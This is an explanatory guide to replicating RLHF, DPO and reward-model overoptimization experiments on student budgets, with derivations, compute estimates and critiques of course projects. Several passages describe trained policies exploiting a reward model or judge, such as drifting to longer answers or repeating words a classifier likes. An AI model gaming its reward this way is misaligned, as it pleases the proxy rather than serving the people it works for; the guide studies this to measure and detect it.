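# Replicating RLHF, DPO and reward-model overoptimization on a student budget

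## What preference learning is, and what a student replication can aim for

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable. This suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as a faithful summary or a tactful reply. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and games, then on summaries of web posts. It became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

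The starting point is a model that only predicts text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model trained only to predict text, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the definition of a common year. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further from that base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

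Preference learning explains only part of the difference. According to Lambert, a model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating good answers, preference training mostly shapes style and brings a smaller gain in ability, and many developers now add a third stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. So a student who tests factual knowledge after preference training may well see no change in the score, even if the training worked.

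### The pipeline and its formulas

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

The classic pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to raise the sum of log π(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎), the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The loss excludes the prompt tokens. After SFT, the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model π_ref, to measure later changes against.

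Next come the preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. To turn such choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of somebody preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

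where σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If one summary has reward 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82: about 82 readers in 100 should prefer the first.

Nobody observes r, so the trainer fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model whose output layer produces one number in place of a next-token prediction. For each pair its loss is

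loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

For the two summaries above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first and 1.70 if the annotator chose the second. A reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If the training loss stays at that value, the model has learned nothing from the labels.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to both summaries' scores changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a reward of 2 on another. *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the spring 2025 project handout for Stanford's CS 224R, builds its evaluation around this. Students score the trained model's answer and a comparison model's answer to the same prompt, record which scored higher, and average those wins over prompts.

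The last step trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying far from the reference model. The objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the answers that the policy generates. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

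A toy example shows the effect of β. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37 nats. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.04, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the gain, and the best policy gives the better answer a probability of only 0.62.

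The penalty is there because the reward model is wrong in places. It was trained on a finite set of noisy choices, and a policy trained to maximize its scores will learn to produce the answers it overrates. Lambert calls the learned reward a proxy objective at best and mentions length as a common problem, since training can drift towards longer answers. Later sections cover the overoptimization experiments, which examine what happens as the policy is optimized harder against the reward model.

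Some code logs KL divergence per token and some logs it over the whole answer, which causes trouble when students compare their plots with published ones. The whole-answer figure is the sum of the contributions of its tokens, so a policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats away after 200 tokens.

Several methods can be used to optimise this objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model minus the KL penalty, and updates the policy in small steps to make the better answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without sampling or a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, which is possible because an algebraic formula links a reward to the policy that maximises the objective. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's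 weights unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so raising n has roughly the same effect as lowering beta in training.

Students will also meet REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler relative of PPO. It draws k answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other k − 1. The Stanford handout's general formula for this kind of update mistakenly subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, so implementing it as printed would train the policy to earn low rewards.

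### Four things called replication

"Replication" can mean rerunning released code, repeating a study at its original size, repeating it with smaller models, or checking only that an effect is in the same direction. These differ greatly in cost and in what a success would mean.

Rerunning released code tests whether the published program produces the published number. It takes little compute when the models are small, and it catches missing settings and undocumented steps, but it cannot catch a mistake in the program. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scoring them mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. The code never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, so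 the three runs were identical, and rerunning the code would have reproduced the same score. After Li fixed the fault, runs with three different seeds averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61.

Repeating a study at its original size means using the same model size, data and measurement, with new runs and perhaps new code. Students usually don't have enough GPU memory for this. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory used by the text in the batch. Li, who had H100 cards with 80 gigabytes each, judged full training at that size infeasible and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Students can generally repeat a study at full size only if it was small to begin with, like the film-review experiment in the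 original DPO paper, which used a GPT-2 model with under a billion parameters.

Smaller models put almost everything in this field within reach, but their results may not carry over to larger ones. In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, plain SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, 38.7%. At 7 billion the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. Rankings can also change between smaller models. An online reinforcement learning method scored slightly below DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and almost nine points above it at 1.5 billion, so two student teams using those two models could honestly report contradictory results.

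It is hard to tell how far the reversal extends beyond maths. The preference pairs in Li's study came from the models' own attempts at the problems, without human judgement, and all the models belonged to one family. Answer formatting also explains part of the reversal. The main score counted an answer only if it followed a strict format, and at 3 billion parameters the untrained model got 10.7% under that rule but 62.9% when the scorer looked for the number anywhere in the text. The adapters used at 7 billion are a less likely cause, because Li trained SFT, DPO and SimPO with and without them at 3 billion and found little difference. Even so, a small model looks like the wrong place to test a claim that one method beats another on a large model.

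A less demanding goal is to check only the direction of an effect, such as whether DPO improves on SFT, or whether the true quality of answers eventually falls while the proxy score keeps rising. A team can use its own choice of model and data, and its numbers don't have to match published ones. But it is easy to get the predicted direction by luck. If a method had no effect, a single run would still match the prediction half the time, and three independent seeds would all match it one time in eight. A direction check therefore needs several seeds and a prediction written down before the first run. Extra seeds don't protect against bugs in the code, because every run shares them.

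In one term, a student can check the direction of nearly all the results covered in the following sections and repeat most of them at a smaller scale. Few can be repeated at the original size. Where the released code still works, rerunning it is a sensible way to spend the first week. The most useful project is probably a scaled-down repetition in which the student predicts the direction of an effect or the shape of a curve in advance, then reports the numbers without requiring them to match the original results.

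### What courses give students to work with

Student budgets are small, but they buy more GPU time than one might expect. In spring 2025, Stanford gave each CS 224R student $100 of cloud credit, which it estimated would buy more than 200 hours of GPU time, depending on the card. The credit also had to cover homework. Teams could have up to three members.

Two hundred hours for $100 is about 50 cents an hour, which rents a modest GPU. At the $3 an hour that Li assumes for an H100, a student's credit lasts 33 hours and a team's pooled credit lasts 100. Li's whole study took about 235 H100-hours, or roughly $705, for some 240 runs. At around an hour per run, a team of three could afford several dozen short runs and still have credit left for homework. But the cost per run varies widely. At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's online reinforcement learning runs cost 46 times as much as the offline ones,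 mainly because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. A budget that covers a large DPO sweep may therefore cover only a few PPO runs.

Time is the tighter limit. Stanford's 2025 teams had a little over six weeks between their proposal on 25 April and their final report on 9 June. They had to have SFT, DPO and RLOO working on two tasks by 23 May, which left 17 days for their own research, with a poster session in the middle. They also had to write the first implementation without AI coding tools. The window was shorter the following year. Stanford's course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists a proposal on 1 May and a report on 8 June, with a homework deadline and an exam in between, though teams doing the standard project had to finish an SFT milestone by the proposal date. By then, students ran their jobs on Modal, which rents out GPUs by the job.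 Stanford's *Modal Compute Guide* (2026) warns that large sweeps can use up credit quickly and explains how to cap the number of jobs running at once.

Ohio State University's *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) is a more forgiving assignment. It gives each student $250 of credit on Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines Lab that runs the heavy computation remotely while students write their training code on a laptop. Tinker charges by the token and trains only with low-rank adapters. Teams of two or three train Llama 3.2 1B with SFT and then DPO, and compare the two stages on tests of instruction-following, safety, maths and coding. The instructors expect the credit to be more than enough and will not top it up.

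The project document contains no dates, but most of the project work presumably fell in the second half of the term. Ohio State University's *CSE 5525* catalogue entry gives the course 14 weeks, and the course page, *Foundations of Speech and Language Processing* (2026), lists the third homework as due on 11 March.

Students elsewhere may have less. Bereyhi (2025), in *Using RL to Finetune a Language Model*, a project brief from the University of Toronto, calls full RLHF "extremely compute-intensive" and keeps the task feasible with very small models, short texts and a few thousand update steps. Teams find their own computers and can use a ready-made sentiment classifier as the reward. At the University of Washington, students in one class could work in groups of up to four and use Google Colab or a shared server with two 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 Ti cards, according to the course page. By the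 rule of 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a model with half a billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes and just about fits on one card, while a model with a billion takes 16 and does not. Students there can now apply for $250 of GPU credit, according to the University of Washington's *April 2026 Maintenance Update* (2026).

A replication alone seldom earns full marks. Ohio State University awards about 70% of the project grade for a correct and well-analysed baseline and the rest for one or two extensions. Stanford gave half the project grade to the extension. Neither asked students to build a better model than anyone else's, and Ohio State's grading criteria include honest discussion of negative results. Its suggested extensions include sweeping beta, adding noise to the preference labels, and comparing DPO with PPO on equal compute. Each could be built around replicating a published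 result.

### Datasets and models in the sections ahead

Five public datasets recur.

- IMDb reviews: 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They contain no preference pairs, so researchers generate reviews and let a sentiment classifier choose between them.
- Reddit TL;DR: posts with the short summaries that their authors wrote, to which OpenAI added about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries.
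- Anthropic HH: about 170,000 pairs of conversations with an AI assistant, in which crowdworkers judged helpfulness or harmlessness.
- UltraFeedback: around 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models, and scores from GPT-4. A popular version reduces them to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.
- AlpacaFarm: a set of instructions with comparisons from people, and cheaper ones from language models that imitate human annotators.

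The models come from four families, all free to download.

- GPT-2: OpenAI's 2019 series, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. DistilGPT2 is a compressed version with 82 million.
- Pythia: a research series from the non-profit EleutherAI, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every size saw the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons across sizes cleaner.
- Qwen: Alibaba's series. The 2.5 generation includes models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.
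- Llama 3.2 1B: the smallest text model in Meta's 2024 release, with about 1.2 billion parameters.

The Qwen and Llama models come in a base version and an "instruct" version, and the choice affects what a replication measures. An instruct model has already gone through SFT and preference training, so a student's DPO run on it measures the effect of additional preference training. Li started from instruct models because practitioners usually do. Stanford required the base version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and used the instruct version as the model to beat.

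## Direct preference optimization on film-review sentiment

Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and first tested it on a deliberately simple task, making a GPT-2 model continue film reviews in a positive tone. This is the easiest of the seven replication targets. Working through the derivation before writing any code helps, because a student will log and plot the quantities in it.

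### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a single prompt x, both terms are averages over answers that the policy generates, so they fit into one expectation:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

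minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression under the fraction bar, except that the lower expression doesn't sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every answer y

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

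The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so training can change only the KL term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy's probabilities are therefore the reference model's, multiplied by exp(r/β) for each answer and rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 1 and 0, setting β = 2 multiplies the better answer's probability by 1.65. After rescaling, it is 0.62, as before.

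Nobody can compute π* this way for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula around and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the policy in training where π* stands, and using the ordinary reward-model loss, gives the DPO loss:

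loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ] − β log[ π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ] )

Each logarithm is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. The whole expression inside σ is the margin.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 nats, so the policy assigns it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it is under the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If a student's code logs a different loss at step zero, something is wrong, perhaps a mismatched reference model or active dropout.

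The gradient shows which pairs drive the training. Write r̂(y) for β times an answer's log-ratio, the "implicit reward". Then:

gradient of the loss = −β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]

The term in square brackets gives the descent step its direction, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair. In the worked example the weight is 0.38. If the two log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.62, so pairs that the model still gets wrong get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the weight out can make the model's text degenerate. Their appendix prints the weight with its two terms in the wrong order, which doesn't affect code that uses automatic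 differentiation but will confuse anyone checking the gradient by hand.

The weight also explains how β limits drift even though the loss contains no explicit KL penalty. A pair's weight falls below 0.01 only when its log-ratios are nearly 50 nats apart at β = 0.1, but five nats are enough at β = 1. A larger β therefore reduces a pair's influence on the policy sooner. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so the chosen answer's own probability can fall during training, a problem discussed in a later section.

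### The original experiment

Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews to make the reference model. They describe this stage as training until convergence in the main text but as one pass over part of the data in the appendix, so a replicator has to choose between them.

The prompts were 25,000 openings from real reviews, each 2 to 8 tokens long. The reference model wrote four continuations of each opening, and a ready-made sentiment classifier scored each continuation by its probability of being positive. In each of the six possible pairs per prompt, the continuation with the higher score became the chosen answer. This produced about 150,000 preference pairs without human labelling.

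The team ran DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. It ran PPO with target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, both with a reward model fitted to the pairs and with direct access to the classifier's score. It also ran two simpler baselines: SFT on only the chosen answers, and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's per-example weighting. The sweep took 22 runs. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the policy's average classifier score and its KL divergence from the reference model on test prompts, then plotted one against the other.

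Reward and KL divergence need to be reported together. A policy that answers every prompt with the same sentence of praise gets a high reward but has a very large KL divergence, while an untrained policy has a KL divergence of zero but no gain in reward. A run lies on the frontier if no other run has both a higher reward and a lower KL. In the published plot, DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO runs trained on the true reward.

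That plot is stronger evidence about DPO than about PPO. The PPO runs with the true reward had, if anything, better information than DPO, so their lower curve must reflect how well those particular runs optimised. The people who tuned PPO had also invented DPO. The 22 runs were spread over so many settings that there was room for only about one run each, so the plot doesn't show how far the curves would shift with other seeds. A student who reproduces a rising DPO curve has replicated the useful part. Showing that PPO lies below it requires a well-tuned PPO, which is a separate project.

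### What a rerun found about beta

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, repeated the task with GPT-2 large while testing their own variant of DPO. The variant demands a bigger margin when the classifier scores are further apart. They used a different classifier and generated two continuations per prompt instead of four. Their plain DPO runs at β = 0.5 are the most useful published numbers for planning a replication:

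| Preference pairs | KL from reference model (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 7,500 | 4.13 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 32.32 | 0.86 |

Doubling the data at a fixed β multiplied the KL divergence by about 80. Going from 7,500 pairs to 10,000 added 28 nats of KL divergence but only 0.03 of reward.

β does not fix the KL divergence by itself, although the derivation might suggest that it does. This is likely because a classifier labels the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weaker of two answers should sometimes win, but a classifier gives the same pair the same label every time, so the loss on that pair keeps shrinking however large the margin gets. The final policy then depends on the number of updates and the learning rate as well as on β.

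DPO here optimises a somewhat different reward from PPO with the classifier. DPO fits whatever reward would explain the labels, and labels that are never wrong imply a far steeper reward than the classifier's probability, which stays between 0 and 1. A β of 0.1 in DPO is therefore not comparable to a KL coefficient of 0.1 in PPO, and the only fair horizontal axis for plotting the two methods together is the measured KL divergence.

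Raising β can even increase the KL divergence from the reference model. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compared DPO with other losses on the same task, using a GPT-2 model and values of β from 0.025 to 1. At 0.5 and 1, the KL divergence tended to rise and the reward to fall, although a stronger pull towards the reference model should have lowered both. A student who gets such a result should check for a bug first, but the code may be correct.

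### Why this is the cheapest target

The classifier that made the pairs is the true reward by construction, so a team can evaluate a model by generating a few hundred short continuations and scoring them with this small classifier. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used an earlier version of the task, in which GPT-2 wrote 48 tokens per review. At that length, the 256 test prompts that Amini and colleagues used would produce about 12,000 tokens. Scoring them requires no human raters or paid judge model, so a team can afford to evaluate every checkpoint.

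Training also takes little compute. One run by Amini and colleagues took about 20 minutes on two RTX 4090 cards, including evaluation. Five betas with three seeds each would take about five hours on the same machine, or 10 GPU-hours. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-2 large needs a little over 12 gigabytes for full training, and the frozen reference model needs up to 3 more. With short texts, both should fit on a single 24-gigabyte card.

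Those 20-minute runs used at most 10,000 pairs. With the original 150,000, a run would take around five hours if time scales linearly, and running the four original betas with three seeds each would take about 120 GPU-hours. That is over half of what Stanford estimated one student's credit would buy. This is therefore one of the few results in the field that a student team can repeat at its original size, though I expect most teams would learn more from a smaller dataset and more seeds.

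Much of the code is available in rycolab's *ODPO* repository, which accompanies the offset paper. The repository includes the sentiment data and a program that measures KL divergence and reward. Setting the offset coefficient alpha to zero gives plain DPO. Students have to supply the fine-tuned GPT-2 large model themselves.

### The Pythia-70m version

Arike, Mendez and two colleagues tried a much smaller replication in a Google Colab notebook at a 2023 interpretability hackathon. To find out why DPO had done better than PPO, they trained a model with each method and compared the two models' internals in *A Comparative Analysis of Direct Preference Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization*.

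They replaced GPT-2 large with Pythia-70m, a model about an eleventh of its size, and fine-tuned their own GPT-2 classifier on the labelled reviews. For each review opening, they sampled several continuations and kept only the most positive and the least positive as a pair. Their DPO prompts were 100 tokens long in the first round and 25 in the second, compared with 2 to 8 in the original. They describe no SFT stage on film reviews, so the policy apparently had to learn to write reviews and to make them positive at the same time.

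The team did two training runs with each method. The first used 25,000 examples, with different settings for DPO and PPO. The second used 10,000 examples, with the settings matched where possible. The team then tested all the models on 2,000 unseen openings.

After the first round, both trained models did worse than the untrained one. In the second round, PPO produced the largest share of positive continuations. DPO had the best average sentiment score but the smallest share of positive continuations, which suggests that its outputs were either strongly positive or strongly negative. The team also measured how far training moved the model's weights and biases (constants added inside each layer) from their starting values. In the first round, both methods moved the weights about equally far, but PPO moved the biases much further. In the second round, PPO moved both further. None of these results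 supported the team's guess that DPO makes more efficient updates.

Arike and colleagues blamed the settings for the first-round failure and called their conclusions tentative, which seems right. They had time for only two full runs per method, and several things changed between the rounds, including prompt length, answer length and the amount of data. They ran each setting with only one seed. They also used a single β, 0.1, and never plotted reward against the KL divergence of the model's outputs, so their results can't be compared with the original frontier. They set PPO's target KL to 0.1 to match DPO's β, but this didn't make the comparison fair, because the two are different quantities and the original PPO runs aimed for 3 to 12 nats.

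The learning rate is at least as likely to explain this result as the model's size, so the result doesn't show that 70 million parameters are too few. The team used 0.000001, the default in the DPO paper, where the models were many times larger. In *slic-hf*, a small public reproduction of a paper on DPO variants, somvy trained a GPT-2 model on 3,600 film-review pairs with the standard DPO loss at 0.0001, a hundred times higher. For large chat models, by contrast, Lambert recalls that DPO took off only after people discovered how low its learning rate had to be. A student working with a small model is better off testing three or four learning rates in short runs, all at one β, than copying any of these numbers. The runs will show which rates move the margin without ruining the text.

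The notebook shows that four people can build the whole pipeline in a few days on borrowed hardware. A student team with the original GPT-2 recipe, an SFT stage and a few weeks should get much further.

### Does a classifier's verdict say anything about people?

One could object that this experiment has little to do with human preferences. People disagree, contradict themselves and weigh several qualities at once, whereas the classifier applies one criterion with perfect consistency. RLHF is hard largely because the reward model is an imperfect guess at what people want, and this experiment removes that difficulty by treating the classifier as correct. A method could score very well on a sentiment classifier and still learn poorly from 60,000 inconsistent human judgements.

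The objection is right that a student who reproduces the frontier shouldn't overclaim, because the result is no evidence that DPO makes a better assistant. But the experiment tests something narrower, how well an algorithm optimises the objective it was given, and this can only be measured when the reward is known. When a model trained on human labels turns out badly, the cause could be the labels, the fitted reward or the optimiser, and the final win rate doesn't show which. Rafailov and colleagues used film reviews for the narrow question, and summaries and dialogue with human preference data for the wider one.

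If the same classifier produces the labels and scores the results, a policy that has learned the classifier's quirks will look like a success, even if it may only be repeating words like "wonderful". Scoring the results with a second classifier helps detect this. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used two in its film-review experiment. It based the reward model on a classifier first trained on Twitter posts and then adapted to IMDb, and measured the final results with a different one. A student can do the same at almost no cost. If the first classifier's score keeps rising with KL divergence while the second's levels off, the policy is probably exploiting the first. It is also worth spending 15 minutes reading 20 continuations from the high-KL end of the curve.

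Students can also make the labels more like human ones by choosing the preferred answer at random, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring one. The lower-scoring answer then sometimes wins, the derivation's assumption holds exactly, and β should regain more of its control over drift. This is a cheap extension to the basic replication with a clear prediction to test.

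### What to plot

A single final score can't replicate a claim about a trade-off. A faithful small version needs a plot with:

- the average classifier score on held-out prompts on the vertical axis, and the KL divergence over whole answers, in nats, on the horizontal axis
- the SFT model as the starting point, at a KL divergence of zero
- at least four values of β, spread as widely as the original 0.05 to 5
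- at least three training seeds for each β, drawn as separate points
- checkpoints from along each run as well as its end
- the second classifier's score for the same answers, in another colour or panel.

Repeated runs need different training seeds. Amini and colleagues trained at 14 values of β and sampled from each model with two random seeds, which gave 28 points per method. The two points from each model show how much the measurement varies, but not how much the model would change if it were retrained with a different seed. The plot should include every point, even those below the frontier, because a frontier keeps only the best runs and a method with more runs has more chances to look good by luck.

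Students tend to underestimate how much the number of test prompts matters. The measured share of positive answers has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points with 50 prompts, as in somvy's reproduction, and about 2 points with 512.

KL divergence also needs careful measurement. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model with DPO on this task and measured its KL divergence in several ways on 512 prompts. The plain method averages the log-ratio over sampled answers. With one answer per prompt, it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is precise enough for any plot in a student report. Individual answers can give negative values, which is expected. A popular alternative in RLHF libraries adds a correction term to avoid negative values, but here it gave 6.28 nats with a standard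 deviation of 2.54. The best method computed the exact KL divergence over the vocabulary at each token and summed along the answer, which cut the standard deviation to 0.11 with little extra computation. Students who take the KL figure from a library's training log should check which method produced it before plotting it.

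## DPO for instruction following with a half-billion-parameter model

In the film-review experiment, a classifier decides which text is better. Instruction following has no equivalent, because people ask for recipes, code, translations and advice, and no single program can mark all the responses. A student has to get judgements from elsewhere for both training and testing. The default project in Stanford's spring 2025 reinforcement learning course shows how well this works with a very small model. Many teams trained the same model on the same data, and their final reports contain enough detail to compare them.

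### The Stanford task

Teams started from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base and fine-tuned it on SmolTalk, a collection of chat answers written by GPT-4o. The filtered version has about 460,000 training examples. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 training pairs in its two-answer version, using the resulting SFT model as both the starting point and the reference model. Finally, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and used RLOO to train the SFT model against it.

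The judge was Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward, a reward model from Nvidia with 140 times as many parameters as the policy. Teams used its scores to compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which their model's answer scored higher than the answer from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. Nvidia's hosted version came with 100,000 free calls.

Stanford expected a win rate of at least 60% from both DPO and RLOO, and warned that the requirement could change. It also expected both methods to score higher than the SFT model they started from, and a DPO replication depends on meeting that expectation.

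Beating the Instruct model shows only that one whole training recipe did better than another. If GPT-4o's style happens to suit the judge, a team can pass 60% before DPO begins. To find out what DPO contributed, the team has to compare its DPO and SFT models on the same prompts. Nemotron scores each answer separately, so a team that has scores for SFT, DPO and Instruct can calculate all three head-to-head win rates without another call.

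### Six teams' results

In the table below, "all" means the full UltraFeedback training set, and the opponent Qwen model is in brackets. The names are labels for what each team did differently.

| Team | DPO pairs | Beta | Test prompts | SFT against Qwen | DPO against Qwen | DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-sample team | 100 | not given | 100 | just under 83% (Instruct) | 83% (Instruct) | not given |
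| ORPO team, 512-token training | all | 0.5 | 1,000 | 83.5% (Base) | 58.6% (Base) | 52.3% |
| ORPO team, 256-token training | all | 0.5 | 1,000 | 83.5% (Base) | 63.5% (Base) | 57.4% |
| Best-of-four team | all | 0.1 | not given | 94.5% (Base) | not given | 62.0% |
| Solo student | nearly all | 0.1 | not given | 54.9% (Instruct) | 59.3% (Instruct) | not given |
| Filtering team | 13,434 | 0.1 | 400 | not given | not given | 72% |
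| Curriculum team | not given | 0.1 | 100 | not given | not given | 56%, with 2% ties |

The table leaves out scores from the course leaderboard, which tested models on hidden prompts, because the leaderboard's scale changed during the term. Gao, in *SFT, DPO & RLOO on UltraFeedback & Countdown with Off-Policy Replay*, reported 0.61 at the poster session and 0.1125 for the final submission, and each score beat the target in place at the time.

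The small-sample team has the highest DPO win rate over Instruct, but its result is weak evidence about DPO because SFT had already brought the model to almost the same level. With 100 pairs, DPO makes at most 100 updates per pass, after SFT on some 470,000 examples, so the SFT and DPO models were probably nearly identical. With 500 pairs, the win rate fell below that of SFT. The team suspected overfitting or too much preference training, but 500 pairs are less than 1% of UltraFeedback, and other teams improved on SFT after training on the full dataset. The drop could be due to a poorly chosen learning rate or to chance, since 100 test prompts are too few to separate models this close together.

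DPO won more often than it lost in all five direct comparisons with SFT. The largest margin, the filtering team's 72%, probably overstates the improvement, because the team used Nemotron both to help choose the training labels and to judge the result. The team had Nemotron re-rank the two answers in each pair and dropped every pair whose better answer scored below −10. Some of the gain may therefore come from adaptation to Nemotron's scoring, much as the film-review policy adapts to its classifier's quirks.

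The best-of-four team's 62% is more trustworthy because Nemotron played no part in the DPO training. The team's DPO model ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly. The average log-ratio was about +1.9 nats for chosen answers and −3.9 for rejected ones, so training had moved both in the intended direction. The answers were still uneven, and the model repeated the word "pineapple" dozens of times when asked how to improve a chocolate cake.

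The same team then drew four answers per prompt from the DPO model and kept one that Nemotron scored highly. This raised the win rate over SFT to 93.5%, but most of the increase comes from the selection. If two models are equally good, the best of four answers from one will beat a single answer from the other on 80% of prompts when the same judge selects and scores the answers. A fair test would use a second judge or give the SFT model four attempts too.

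The curriculum team trained low-rank adapters with 0.28% as many parameters as the model, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides plain DPO, the team tried showing the model easy pairs first, and this version beat plain DPO by 57% to 43%. A pair counted as easy if the SFT model gave the two answers very different total log-probabilities. But longer answers have lower totals, so this measure probably picks out pairs with answers of very different lengths, and the curriculum may have taught the model about length first.

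The solo student's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the rejected answers. The student used UltraFeedback for both SFT and DPO, and SFT trained on the chosen answers, so DPO added no new examples of good answers. DPO raised the win rate over Instruct by 4.4 percentage points. That gain is small for a single run, and the student did not report the number of test prompts.

The student's earlier SFT run had a win rate of only 43.8%, and some of its answers repeated "Confidence: 95%" until they reached the length limit. A later run reached 54.9%. The student credited the improvement to a length penalty, which added a term to the loss when a sampled answer was longer than the target. But the length of a sampled answer is a constant in the loss, so ordinary backpropagation gets no gradient from it. The student had also tightened the early-stopping rule, which seems the more likely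 reason for the improvement.

### A DPO model that beat SFT and still looked worse

The ORPO team compared DPO with several newer methods and found it unstable, with a noisy validation loss. Its SFT model beat Qwen Base on 83.5% of prompts, while its two DPO models beat it on 58.6% and 63.5%. By that measure, DPO made the model considerably worse, but both DPO models narrowly beat the SFT model in direct comparisons.

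These results can all be true at once. The better DPO model beat the SFT model on 57.4% of prompts, but it failed to beat Qwen Base on 36.5%, while SFT failed on only 16.5%. If the team used the same answers throughout, SFT beat Qwen Base and DPO did not on at least 20% of prompts. The pattern fits a model that became slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a sizeable minority, perhaps by rambling or repeating itself. If the team generated new answers for each comparison, differences in sampling could also contribute.

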